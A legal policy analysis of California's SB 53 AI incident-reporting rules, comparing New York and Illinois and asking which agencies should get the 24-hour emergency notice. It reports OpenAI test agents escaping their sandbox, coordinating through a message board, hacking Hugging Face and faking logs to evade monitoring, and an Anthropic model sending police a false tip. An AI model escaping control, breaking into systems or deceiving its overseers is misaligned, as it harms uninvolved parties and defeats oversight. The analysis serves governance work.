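SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, but the protection is poorly suited to emergencies. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. It also covers only reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. An employee who called the local police because a dozen patients were in danger would need to rely on the general law instead and point to a violation, perhaps the intrusion into the hospital's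 network.

LawAI notes that California's whistleblower law covers only employees, although AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behavior. A contractor might therefore be the first person to see an agent escape, but would have even less legal protection than an employee for reporting it.

Employee lawsuits are a much better deterrent to retaliation than fines. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. In a lawsuit, a court can award attorney's fees or order temporary relief while the case continues. Once the employee proves that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

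Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns. The company has to update the employee who raised a concern every month and generally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. These quarterly reports could help a board discover months later that the company had missed a notice, but they would arrive far too late for the board to get it sent on time.

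### How a federal rule could displace both duties

Subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 let Cal OES designate a federal substitute by regulation. A developer that declares its intent to follow the substitute, and does follow it, counts as complying with "this section", which means all of section 22757.13, including the 24-hour notice. Such a developer could therefore have no separate duty under SB 53 to warn a local authority about an emergency, even if the substitute required no such warning.

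Cal OES could refuse any document that lacked an emergency notice, and it probably should, because the substitute must be at least "substantially equivalent" to California's rules. But that standard leaves room for judgment. For example, a federal rule might require every incident report within 48 hours, sent only to an agency in Washington. Such a rule would be much stricter than California's 15-day rule but would have no equivalent to the 24-hour notice. Cal OES could reasonably find it substantially equivalent overall, and a sheriff in Fresno might then hear nothing from the developer.

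Cal OES might hear nothing either, because the federal document doesn't have to require reports to California. Cal OES must revoke a designation if the document no longer meets the conditions, but it might struggle to judge how well a system was working without seeing the reports.

There may be no suitable federal rule to designate. Ziosi still describes the federal government as grappling with the same questions about governing advanced AI that California faces. Cal OES could still have designated a guidance document, which doesn't have to be binding. Unless Cal OES has adopted a regulation making such a designation, both California duties apply in full.

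Even without any designation, SB 53 also doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, a military contract might forbid a developer from telling anyone outside the federal government about an incident involving its model. The developer could then argue that it can't lawfully notify the local police, though it might still be able to notify a federal agency.

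### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted laws modeled on SB 53. Both states copied the 24-hour notice almost word for word, and neither specified who should receive it.

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline for ordinary reports under New York's RAISE Act but accepted 72 hours in the final agreement, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In 2026 the legislature replaced the whole statutory article with a version closer to California's. The enacted reporting rules are in the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* created an office in the Department of Financial Services to implement the law, and ordinary reports will go to that office.

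Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and has since become law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, ordinary reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
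| Ordinary report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Ordinary report goes to | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
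| 24-hour notice goes to | An appropriate "authority" | An appropriate "authority" | An appropriate "authority" |
| Ordinary report "subject to" the notice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The reasonable-belief test would matter in the hospital case, assuming the model operated at least partly in New York. If the logs the analyst found on Tuesday morning supported a reasonable belief that a patient had been hurt, New York's ordinary report would be due at 09:00 on Friday, 25 hours before California's emergency notice and 13 days before California's ordinary report.

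But neither state applied the reasonable-belief test to the 24-hour notice, which still depends on what the developer "discovers". A developer that reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and suspects it is about to kill someone, has 72 hours to file the ordinary report and no duty to warn anyone sooner. According to Route Fifty, an earlier version of the New York bill would also have required companies to report if they believed a threat was imminent.

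Illinois largely settled whether the 24-hour notice replaces the later report. It left out the phrase "subject to" and put the 24-hour notice in a separate sentence after the 72-hour duty. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* accordingly says developers must "separately notify" the appropriate authority. New York kept the phrase, so its law leaves the question open, as California's does. A California court could look at the Illinois wording as an example of how to require both reports clearly, but that wording would be weak evidence of what California's legislators meant a year earlier.

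Even in Illinois, the Senate Democrats confused the two duties when they announced the law. They described 24 hours as a faster deadline for the same report to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, but the enacted text doesn't say that.

Illinois and New York can impose higher penalties than California for repeat violations, under the Illinois act and the New York State Legislature's *Section 1427* (2026). New York originally planned much larger penalties, of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. None of the three states fines smaller frontier developers for failing to report.

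Whistleblowers would have somewhat different options in Illinois and New York. Illinois adds its emergency agency to the places where employees who handle safety incidents can safely report a danger. New York's new article has no whistleblower section, but LawAI describes the state's existing law as broader than California's because it protects more than just employees and covers a risk of significant harm to even one person.

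The states also differ on when federal rules can replace their own. New York lets a developer choose the federal route, but the developer must send the state office a copy of every incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. Illinois lets a federal standard replace its whole act, including the 24-hour notice, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. California would lose little by copying New York's rule. The copies would at least keep Cal OES informed, though they would not help the local authority that needed the warning.

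The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also authorizes New York's office to adopt rules to implement the article and to consider additional reporting requirements. The office could probably use this power to publish a list of contacts for different kinds of emergency, or to require a copy of each 24-hour notice. The only regulations SB 53 expressly authorizes Cal OES to make are for designating federal substitutes. Cal OES could still publish a list of suggested contacts, but requiring developers to use it would probably take an amendment.

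## How the law applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. That conclusion looks right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident but open to doubt for the fourth, deception. OpenAI did not have to give the 24-hour notice under any reading of the law, because nothing suggests that the break-in put anyone at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

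### What happened, and when

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 of them found a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and some 700 joined the attack. Mission Local drew on an independent report by the research nonprofit METR. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

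| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training runs try to get around network limits, start leaving each other messages, and reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this in late May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to find that agents have taken over an internal system, which they shut down |
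| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover its own part, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Other accounts give different dates for the intrusion because they start from different events. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, quotes a Politico article that puts the hacking between 9 and 13 July. That range includes the time the agents spent on the open internet before they got into Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* dates the attack itself to 11 July, which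 matches OpenAI's account. The background paper also places the test in late July, probably because the date of OpenAI's announcement was mistaken for the date of the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't know whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, when its staff found stolen credentials and Hugging Face recognized them. As in the invented hospital case, neither side could explain the incident alone.

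If SB 53 had covered the incident, the earlier warnings would have made it hard to say when OpenAI "discovered" it. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the messages in early July. A regulator might have dated the discovery to May, while OpenAI's lawyers might have dated it to 20 July. OpenAI has conceded that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

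### What Cal OES told the Assembly

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at Cal OES, discussed this intrusion and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta when he testified at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He called them the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models acting on their own to compromise the live systems of uninvolved parties. He also acknowledged that the information had come from voluntary disclosure, not from a legal duty to report.

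Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but he didn't answer yes or no. When she asked whether the law gave the state enough information, he said Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change.

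Snow didn't explain which threshold he meant or go through the four kinds of incident. A short answer at a hearing also carries less weight than a formal decision, and the Attorney General or a court could disagree.

Legislators had incomplete accounts of the law before them. Bauer-Kahan described a loss of control as reportable only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That is roughly the test for catastrophic risk, but a loss of control is reportable if it injures one person. The background paper was more accurate, listing incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither account mentioned deception, the only kind of incident that is reportable without any harm.

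### Did the intrusion meet any of the four definitions?

**Stolen or altered weights.** The agents copied private code and took credentials from Hugging Face, which found no sign of tampering with its public models. Even if the agents had stolen a frontier model's weights, the theft would have counted only if it resulted in death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either.

The break-in doesn't count as a loss of control under SB 53 because it apparently killed or injured nobody. It was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, since the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, entered another company's systems and kept going for days before OpenAI realized what they had done.

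OpenAI may not accept even that description. John Lindsay, who leads its strategic security engagement, told the Assembly that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings. He said whether the term applies depends partly on whether a model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether people could contain it, but he declined to classify the incident while the investigation continued. An agent can pursue its assigned goal by means its developer has forbidden, so OpenAI would have a weak argument if it said its agents were under control because they were trying to pass the test.

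Without the injury requirement, the intrusion might well have been reportable. The July 2025 version of the bill also counted a loss of control that damaged property or cost money, and Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists.

The agents' behavior fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But no account of the incident describes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it is too small to meet a strict reading of the catastrophic harm clause.

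Regulators have a better argument under the looser reading, which counts early harm once a catastrophic event is under way. Many companies download models and software from Hugging Face, so an intruder that corrupted those files could conceivably have caused enormous damage, even if the first losses were small. But the agents were looking for test answers, and Hugging Face verified that its published software was clean. Regulators would find it difficult to show that this intrusion carried a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar loss.

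Snow's conclusion is open to question on the deception clause. The independent investigators found that agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs to avoid detection, according to a letter to OpenAI from Casar (2026), a member of Congress. If those efforts misled OpenAI's own monitoring, they look like deceptive techniques against the developer.

SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its deception clause, and only those designed to elicit deception. Two press accounts overstate this exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes all reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. The escape didn't count as a loss of control because nobody was hurt, not because it happened during a test.

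The exclusion probably doesn't apply even to the deception clause. OpenAI designed the test to measure whether a model could find and exploit security flaws, not whether it would falsify records. KQED itself points out that OpenAI told the models to hack but not to break into another company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off encourages every kind of evasion. But by that reasoning, a developer could excuse almost any deception that happened during a difficult test.

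It is harder to tell whether the deception demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI gave regulators some useful evidence by describing the incident as unprecedented and writing that the agents' capabilities represented "a critical shift in the security landscape".

OpenAI could make a good argument that the incident revealed a badly secured test more than an increased danger to the public. It found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it never meant to release. This argument is weaker under SB 53 than it might be elsewhere, because the act also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally.

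Cal OES couldn't have weighed the published evidence before Snow testified, because OpenAI and the investigators didn't release their findings until 16 days later. The agency should reconsider the question, this time with the deception clause in mind. Even if it changed its view, OpenAI would have owed only the 15-day report, because deceiving a developer's monitoring system to steal test answers doesn't put anyone's life in imminent danger.

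Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told the Assembly that one of the models involved in the company's incidents was not a frontier model. If that model was below SB 53's computing threshold, the act wouldn't have required a report about it even if it had caused a death. Guru suggested that legislators consider whether the threshold was too high.

### Which authorities OpenAI told

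OpenAI says it contacted the authorities, but it has been vague about which ones. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED gives no names or dates. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), including its updates of 28 and 29 July, doesn't mention notifying any government agency.

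At the August hearing, Lindsay said that OpenAI had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with the US and UK governments' AI institutes. That is useful, but it is not the same as notifying an agency that can respond to an emergency. Later that month, a spokesperson promised to share the technical report with "relevant government authorities" (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Casar had asked the company whether it had told law enforcement or any agency about the incident. On 2 September, he complained that its 31 August reply named none.

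Cal OES and the California Attorney General have both been in touch with OpenAI. Snow described continuing work with the company, and Attorney General Rob Bonta told Politico that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Neither official has said publicly who made the first contact. OpenAI has not publicly said that any law required these communications, and Snow's testimony implies that SB 53 did not.

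The clearest report to law enforcement came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had contacted agencies by 16 July. It didn't say which agencies. At that point it could describe the break-in but not identify the intruder. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

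The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer can choose the right authority within 24 hours. OpenAI went public about a day after discovering its role, so it probably could have called an agency in that time. But by then the break-in had been over for a week.

### How officials responded

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the result, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and a sensible law wouldn't do so, because an ordinary theft of customer records from an AI company has little to do with frontier models. But that is no reason for a law about frontier models to leave out an attack that those models carried out by themselves.

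Bauer-Kahan was more worried about the law as a whole. She told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that the act left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. She thought the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably be more helpful than anything the law required. Since the incidents, Cal-CSIC has briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties, apparently because state officials saw some need to remind them. Still, an absence of reports wouldn't prove that companies are breaking the law, because so few incidents are reportable.

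Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 a strong law, but that his work on AI isn't finished. He later told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because its requirements could be triggered in several ways.

He may be right, but that bill's reporting deadline alone would not have helped much. If its 72 hours had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to tell the Attorney General, two days after it told the public. The bill's outside audits might have done more by finding the weaknesses in OpenAI's testing earlier. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, made a similar argument to Mission Local.

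Bonta has gone further than Cal OES. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena for information about cybersecurity incidents and risks at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He has since sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

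According to CBS News, the lawsuit is about how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, not whether it should have reported the intrusion. California can therefore try to hold a developer responsible for an incident even if SB 53 didn't require a report, though a lawsuit months later can't replace a warning.

### OpenAI's request to amend the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". This meant conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to the text in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

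*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that OpenAI wanted rules that go beyond reporting and require monitoring. OpenAI's published request does not mention the 24-hour notice or ask the Legislature to name a recipient for it. It also does not expressly ask for a change to the definition of a critical safety incident.

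Monitoring alone wouldn't have alerted anyone outside the company. OpenAI's tools raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, but its staff let testing continue after the first alarm and resumed it two days after the second. A duty to report the agents' conduct could have helped. If a 15-day deadline had run from 26 May, when agents reached the internet, Cal OES would have received a report by 10 June, a month before the break-in. If it had run from 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face.

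SB 53 already applies to a company that has begun training a frontier model, and its definition of an incident isn't limited to released models, although The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI's aim as extending the act to models still in training. The harm requirement was a much bigger obstacle to reporting this intrusion than the stage of development.

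The request also drew suspicion about OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new monitoring rules could create a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller competitors would struggle to afford. He accepted that the rules might also be necessary. Calvin welcomed the specific proposal because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

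OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time, according to The Next Web. By the start of October, Governor Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. CBS News does not link either bill to SB 53, and it is unclear whether any legislator has introduced the amendments OpenAI wanted.

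## Which agencies would receive the notice

A frontier developer that must give the 24-hour notice can send it to almost any public body able to deal with the danger, and one recipient is enough. The local police would qualify if an escaped AI agent were tampering with a hospital's infusion pumps, and the county health officer would qualify if people had caught a pathogen that a model helped someone make. The FBI would qualify in most cases.

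SB 53 describes the recipient in four short phrases, and lawyers could disagree about each of them.

### "An authority, including"

The developer must disclose the incident to "an authority, including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency". California courts ordinarily treat "including" as introducing examples, so other public bodies, such as a health department, can also receive the notice. The drafting history fits this reading. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed the emergency notice, its synopsis described the recipient as "the appropriate law enforcement authority", but the enacted wording is wider.

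SB 53 doesn't define "public safety agency", but California's 911 law does. That definition governs only the 911 rules, but it is a reasonable guide. Counsel Stack's *California § 53102* defines the term as a division of a public agency that provides emergency services such as firefighting, police or medical help. Public.Law's *Government Code section 53101* defines a "public agency" as the state or a local body at least partly inside California.

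Fire departments, sheriffs and county ambulance services fit that definition. Federal agencies and other states' agencies don't, so they would have to qualify as law enforcement or under the general word "authority". The FBI is plainly law enforcement. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies and governments defend themselves against cyberattacks but has no police powers, so it would have to qualify as an "authority".

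Under the 911 definition, a developer that warned a county hospital's emergency department might already have given the legal notice, because the hospital belongs to a public agency that provides emergency medical services. A private hospital isn't an authority of any kind, so a developer that warned one would still owe the notice, even though the warning would help patients just as much.

Cal OES can probably receive the notice when the incident suits its role, though this is less clear. The list of recipients is open-ended, and Cal OES is a state agency that handles emergencies and has a Public Safety Communications Division, according to Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 53126.5*. A lawyer could still argue that the Legislature omitted Cal OES on purpose, because the preceding paragraph, on 15-day reports, names it. A cyberattack spreading through hospitals in several counties would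 suit Cal OES better than a single user planning a shooting in Fresno, which would not qualify, because the state's cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC, is part of Cal OES.

When Cal OES qualifies to receive the imminent-danger notice, one message could serve as both that notice and the ordinary report if it arrived within 24 hours and contained the four items the ordinary report requires. A cautious developer would label it as both.

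### "With jurisdiction"

Jurisdiction is legal power over a place, a person or a subject. The act doesn't specify what the agency must have jurisdiction over, and an AI incident can involve several places. Suppose a thief in San Diego steals a model's weights from a developer in San Francisco. He runs the model on rented servers in Sacramento and uses it to attack a hospital in Fresno, where a patient is hurt. Police in all four cities could claim some jurisdiction.

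Fresno is the best choice because the people at risk are there, and the developer owes the notice only if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. San Diego is second because officers there could arrest the thief. The San Francisco police would be easiest to call for a company that already knows its local officers, but they would have to pass the message on.

Notifying a police force with no power over any part of the incident would probably not be enough, because the authority must be "appropriate" even if it need not have jurisdiction. A careless developer could also argue that any police force anywhere will do, because "with jurisdiction" comes directly after "public safety agency" and could be read as limiting only those agencies.

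Location limits federal agencies' jurisdiction less. The FBI investigates computer crimes that cross state lines and biological weapons threats anywhere in the country. This makes it the safest single choice for a developer worried about compliance, though it isn't always the fastest to help.

A recent case at the AI developer Anthropic shows that the right recipient can be far from California and still be easy to identify. In July 2026, a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done, so a list of contacts would have saved little time. SB 53 probably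 didn't require the notice, since nothing suggests that the tip hurt anyone.

### "Appropriate based on the nature of that incident"

This phrase ties the choice of agency to the kind of danger, so a developer can't simply pick the agency it knows best. The act's findings help explain what "appropriate" should mean. One of them, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), presents timely reporting as a way for public authorities to respond to threats. An appropriate authority should therefore be able to begin protecting people, or to quickly reach someone who will.

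By this test, the county health officer is appropriate for an outbreak and the fire department for a gas leak, but a body that only studies AI incidents is not appropriate for either.

The Attorney General would later judge the developer's choice of agency, and then a court might. The act exempts honest and reasonable mistakes from its ban on misleading statements, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025. It has no such exemption for choosing the wrong authority, so a large developer that notified the wrong agency on time and in good faith could in theory be fined.

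A fine seems unlikely if the developer had a sensible reason for choosing the agency and the agency passed the notice on promptly. The act requires notice to "an" appropriate authority, so the developer doesn't have to find the best one. It would help the developer to record its reasons when it chooses the agency.

### "As required by law"

A developer might argue that, under the last phrase, it must disclose an incident only when another law requires it to. Few other laws require an AI company to tell anyone that its model is about to hurt someone, so on this reading hardly any developer would ever owe the 24-hour notice.

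A court would probably reject that argument. The paragraph provides that the developer "shall disclose" the incident, and courts avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect. The phrase also appears with "appropriate" in the description of the authority, so it more naturally helps to identify the recipient. If another law already specifies which agency must receive notice of a certain danger, the developer should notify that agency.

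If a model escaped control, damaged the cooling equipment at its developer's own data center and released a toxic gas that injured a technician, California's spill-reporting law would identify agencies that the company has to call. In most incidents, though, other laws place the reporting duty on somebody else, such as the chemical plant or the doctor who sees the first patient, so the phrase "as required by law" would not determine which agency the AI developer must notify.

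### Likely recipients for five kinds of danger

The table lists the agencies a developer would most likely need if an event already counts as a critical safety incident. Stolen weights count only if somebody has died or been injured as a result. The State Warning Center is the emergency communications desk at Cal OES. Fusion centers are regional offices where local, state and federal officers share information about threats.

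| Danger | Local | State | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a hospital or utility | Police or sheriff where the victims are | Cal-CSIC, or the State Warning Center at night | FBI and CISA |
| Biological threat | County or city health officer, and police if someone plans a release | Department of Public Health | FBI |
| Chemical release | Fire department and its hazardous-materials team, through 911 | State Warning Center | National Response Center |
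| Violence planned by a user | Police or sheriff near the target and near the user | Regional fusion center | FBI |
| Stolen model weights | Police or sheriff where the harm is occurring | Cal-CSIC | FBI and CISA |

Several agencies may need to know in turn, but a developer would meet its duty under SB 53 by notifying any appropriate one of them. In a fast emergency, the developer should usually contact the local agency first. It can ask the person who answers which other agencies they will notify.

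The row on planned violence matters less than it appears to, because a user who asks a chatbot for help with a shooting has rarely caused a critical safety incident. Most calls to the police about such requests would therefore be voluntary. They may also be the calls AI companies make most often, which would give their staff some practice at finding the right police department.

The act groups chemical and biological dangers together, but they call for different first steps. People near a gas leak need firefighters within minutes, and 911 is the obvious way to get them. A pathogen may have spread for days before anyone falls ill. In that case, a dispatcher might send an ambulance to one address even though the health officer needs to find everyone who was in the building.

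California's 911 systems also don't have to connect callers to a public health officer. Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 53110* requires each system to include police, firefighting, emergency medical and ambulance services. Local agencies may add others, such as poison control or suicide prevention. Neither list includes public health officers or cybersecurity staff, so a developer with a biological or computer emergency should have their direct numbers ready.

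Another limit of 911 is that phone networks generally route calls to a dispatch center near the caller. An engineer in San Francisco who dials 911 about a hospital in Fresno will reach San Francisco dispatchers, who must then find the right number or transfer the call. A developer's emergency plan should explain how to get the ordinary ten-digit number of a distant dispatch center, which takes a minute to look up in advance but may take much longer in the middle of the night.

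### Who answers at night

The 24-hour deadline includes weekends, and a developer might discover a danger at any time. Most of the traditional emergency agencies can take a call at any hour. The state's SB 53 portal is the weakest part of the system for receiving a notice outside business hours.

| Agency | How a developer could reach it outside office hours |
|---|---|
| 911, city police and county sheriffs | By phone at all hours |
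| County or city health officer | Usually through an after-hours duty line |
| California Department of Public Health | Through a duty officer |
| California State Warning Center | By phone at all hours |
| Cal-CSIC, for SB 53 reports | Through a web portal, with no phone number or hours on the page |
| Regional fusion centers | Hours and methods vary, and many prefer online tips |
| FBI | By phone at all hours, or online |
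| CISA | By phone at all hours, or online |
| National Response Center | By phone at all hours |

Cal OES introduces the portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. According to the page, developers and the public can use the portal to confidentially report critical safety incidents, and large developers can use it to submit their summaries of catastrophic risk. The page doesn't mention the 24-hour notice or whom a developer should call about an imminent risk of death.

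That omission is defensible, since the notice doesn't have to go to Cal OES. But some developers will probably send it there anyway, because many law-firm summaries wrongly name Cal OES as the recipient. A company that relied on one of these summaries could submit a web form late on a Friday and believe it had warned the state. Someone at Cal OES might read the form at once, but the agency doesn't promise that on the page.

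Cal OES's State Warning Center already takes urgent calls at all hours. For almost no money, Cal OES could add the center's number to the portal page, with a sentence telling developers to call 911 or the local police first.

The portal's one advantage over the other channels is that Cal OES built it for AI incidents. A dispatcher or an FBI operator would handle the call like any other report of a crime, fire or outbreak. This may work well enough if the caller describes the danger first and explains the model's role afterward. "Someone is changing the doses on the pumps at this hospital" is a better opening than an explanation of how an AI agent escaped its test environment.

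### New federal channels

Federal agencies began setting up their own channels for AI incidents in October 2026. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report these incidents. The next day, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. These include ways to share information with the three agencies.

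The federal practices cover more than SB 53 does. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. They also cover near misses. If the agent in the hospital case had escaped during training or testing, its developer could have used the federal channel in the hour before any patient was hurt, although SB 53 did not require a notice during that hour.

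A message through that channel wouldn't necessarily count as the 24-hour notice. NIST develops technical standards and has no emergency responders, so it would be a poor authority to notify about a patient in danger. The National Security Agency is not much better suited to a local emergency. CISA would be a better choice, at least for cyberattacks. A developer that reports to all three should still call someone closer to the people at risk.

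There is some evidence from Europe that developers will notify an agency when the law names one. The EU's AI Act directs providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, states that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, though the company has been vague about which American agencies it told. One notification doesn't show that naming the recipient made the difference, since the EU's trigger for reporting also differs from California's.

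### A hospital in another state

The hospital case, in which one patient is hurt and others are still connected to the pumps, becomes harder if the developer is in San Francisco, its servers are in Oregon and the hospital is in Reno, Nevada.

The developer should call the hospital first, because a nurse can disconnect a pump long before any agency could arrange it. If the hospital is private, this call doesn't count as the notice, but SB 53 doesn't prevent a developer from warning victims before officials.

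The second call should go to the police in Reno, who have jurisdiction over the place where people may die. They are a law enforcement agency under any ordinary meaning of the term. California's definition of a public safety agency doesn't cover them, but SB 53 doesn't use that definition. Nor does the act limit the authority to one in California. Reading in that limit would be strange, because a California company would have to warn a California agency about patients in Nevada but could ignore the police ten minutes away.

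The developer should call the FBI third, because the intrusion crossed state lines. Notifying either the Reno police or the FBI alone would satisfy the clause. If the agent had reached hospitals in six states, a developer short of time could give its legal notice to the FBI and use the remaining time to call the hospitals.

Police in Oregon could do very little to help, because the developer controls its own servers and can shut them down without a warrant or an officer. That would change if the agent had copied itself to machines that belong to someone else, since the developer would then need the owner's help, or perhaps a court order, to stop it.

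Cal OES is a doubtful choice as the only emergency recipient here because its responders work for California and the patients are elsewhere. It could call its counterpart in Nevada, but the developer could make that call itself. Cal OES should still get the 15-day report, which doesn't depend on where the victims are.

### Whether developers choose in advance

A developer could settle most of these questions before an emergency by naming the recipients in its published safety framework. As it stood in July 2025, SB 53 would have required each large developer to describe how it would respond to a critical safety incident, including "who the large developer will notify" and when, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

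The same committee's September analysis lists only a duty to describe how the developer approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A framework can satisfy this without naming any agency. The committee described the change as part of simplifying the disclosure rules, but it removed the only provision that would have made large developers consider publicly whom to notify before they had to send a notice.

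Frameworks from before the act took effect suggest that developers prefer general wording. In August 2025, xAI promised to notify relevant law enforcement agencies if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework referred to sharing information with appropriate government authorities when a model posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. These are sensible commitments, but neither names an agency that an engineer on the night shift could call.

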